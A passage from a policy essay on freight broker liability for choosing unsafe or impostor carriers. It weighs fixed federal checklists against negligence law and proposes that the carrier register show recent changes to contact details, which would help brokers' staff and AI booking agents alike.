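Supporters of specific rules can point to the gap Kavanaugh described. Federal regulations require a broker to choose a registered carrier but set no other safety standards for the choice. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of American freight, and truck accidents killed about 5,000 people in 2022. Brokers could use a short list of required checks to program their agents, and courts could use it to decide whether a broker had been careful. Without such a list, a broker learns whether its checks were adequate only after someone has been hurt.

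Brokers object that they are poorly placed to judge thousands of trucking companies, which know their own trucks and drivers much better. They also warn that lawsuits, insurance and extra checks will raise prices for consumers. Kavanaugh called these concerns "legitimate and weighty" and noted that brokers can ask Congress to change the law. The law firm Steptoe & Johnson raises the same possibility in *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*. Congress could, for example, protect brokers that complete a fixed set of checks.

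Such protection would have drawbacks, because a fixed list shows thieves exactly what they must forge and gives a broker that has completed it less reason to look further. The impostor in the Ohio case would have passed any list that relied on the register. Negligence law is less predictable than a fixed list, but it can adapt as thieves change their methods. Ohio and 28 other states told the Supreme Court that liability for ignoring poor safety records gives brokers a strong incentive to choose safe carriers.

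A rule that applied only to AI would also miss much of the problem, since a hurried employee could have booked the same truck. There is a stronger case for rules that address problems individual brokers can't fix themselves. For example, the federal register could show when a carrier's contact details last changed and keep the old ones available to brokers for a month. That would help both employees and AI agents, and would cost much less than having 28,000 brokers each keep dated copies.
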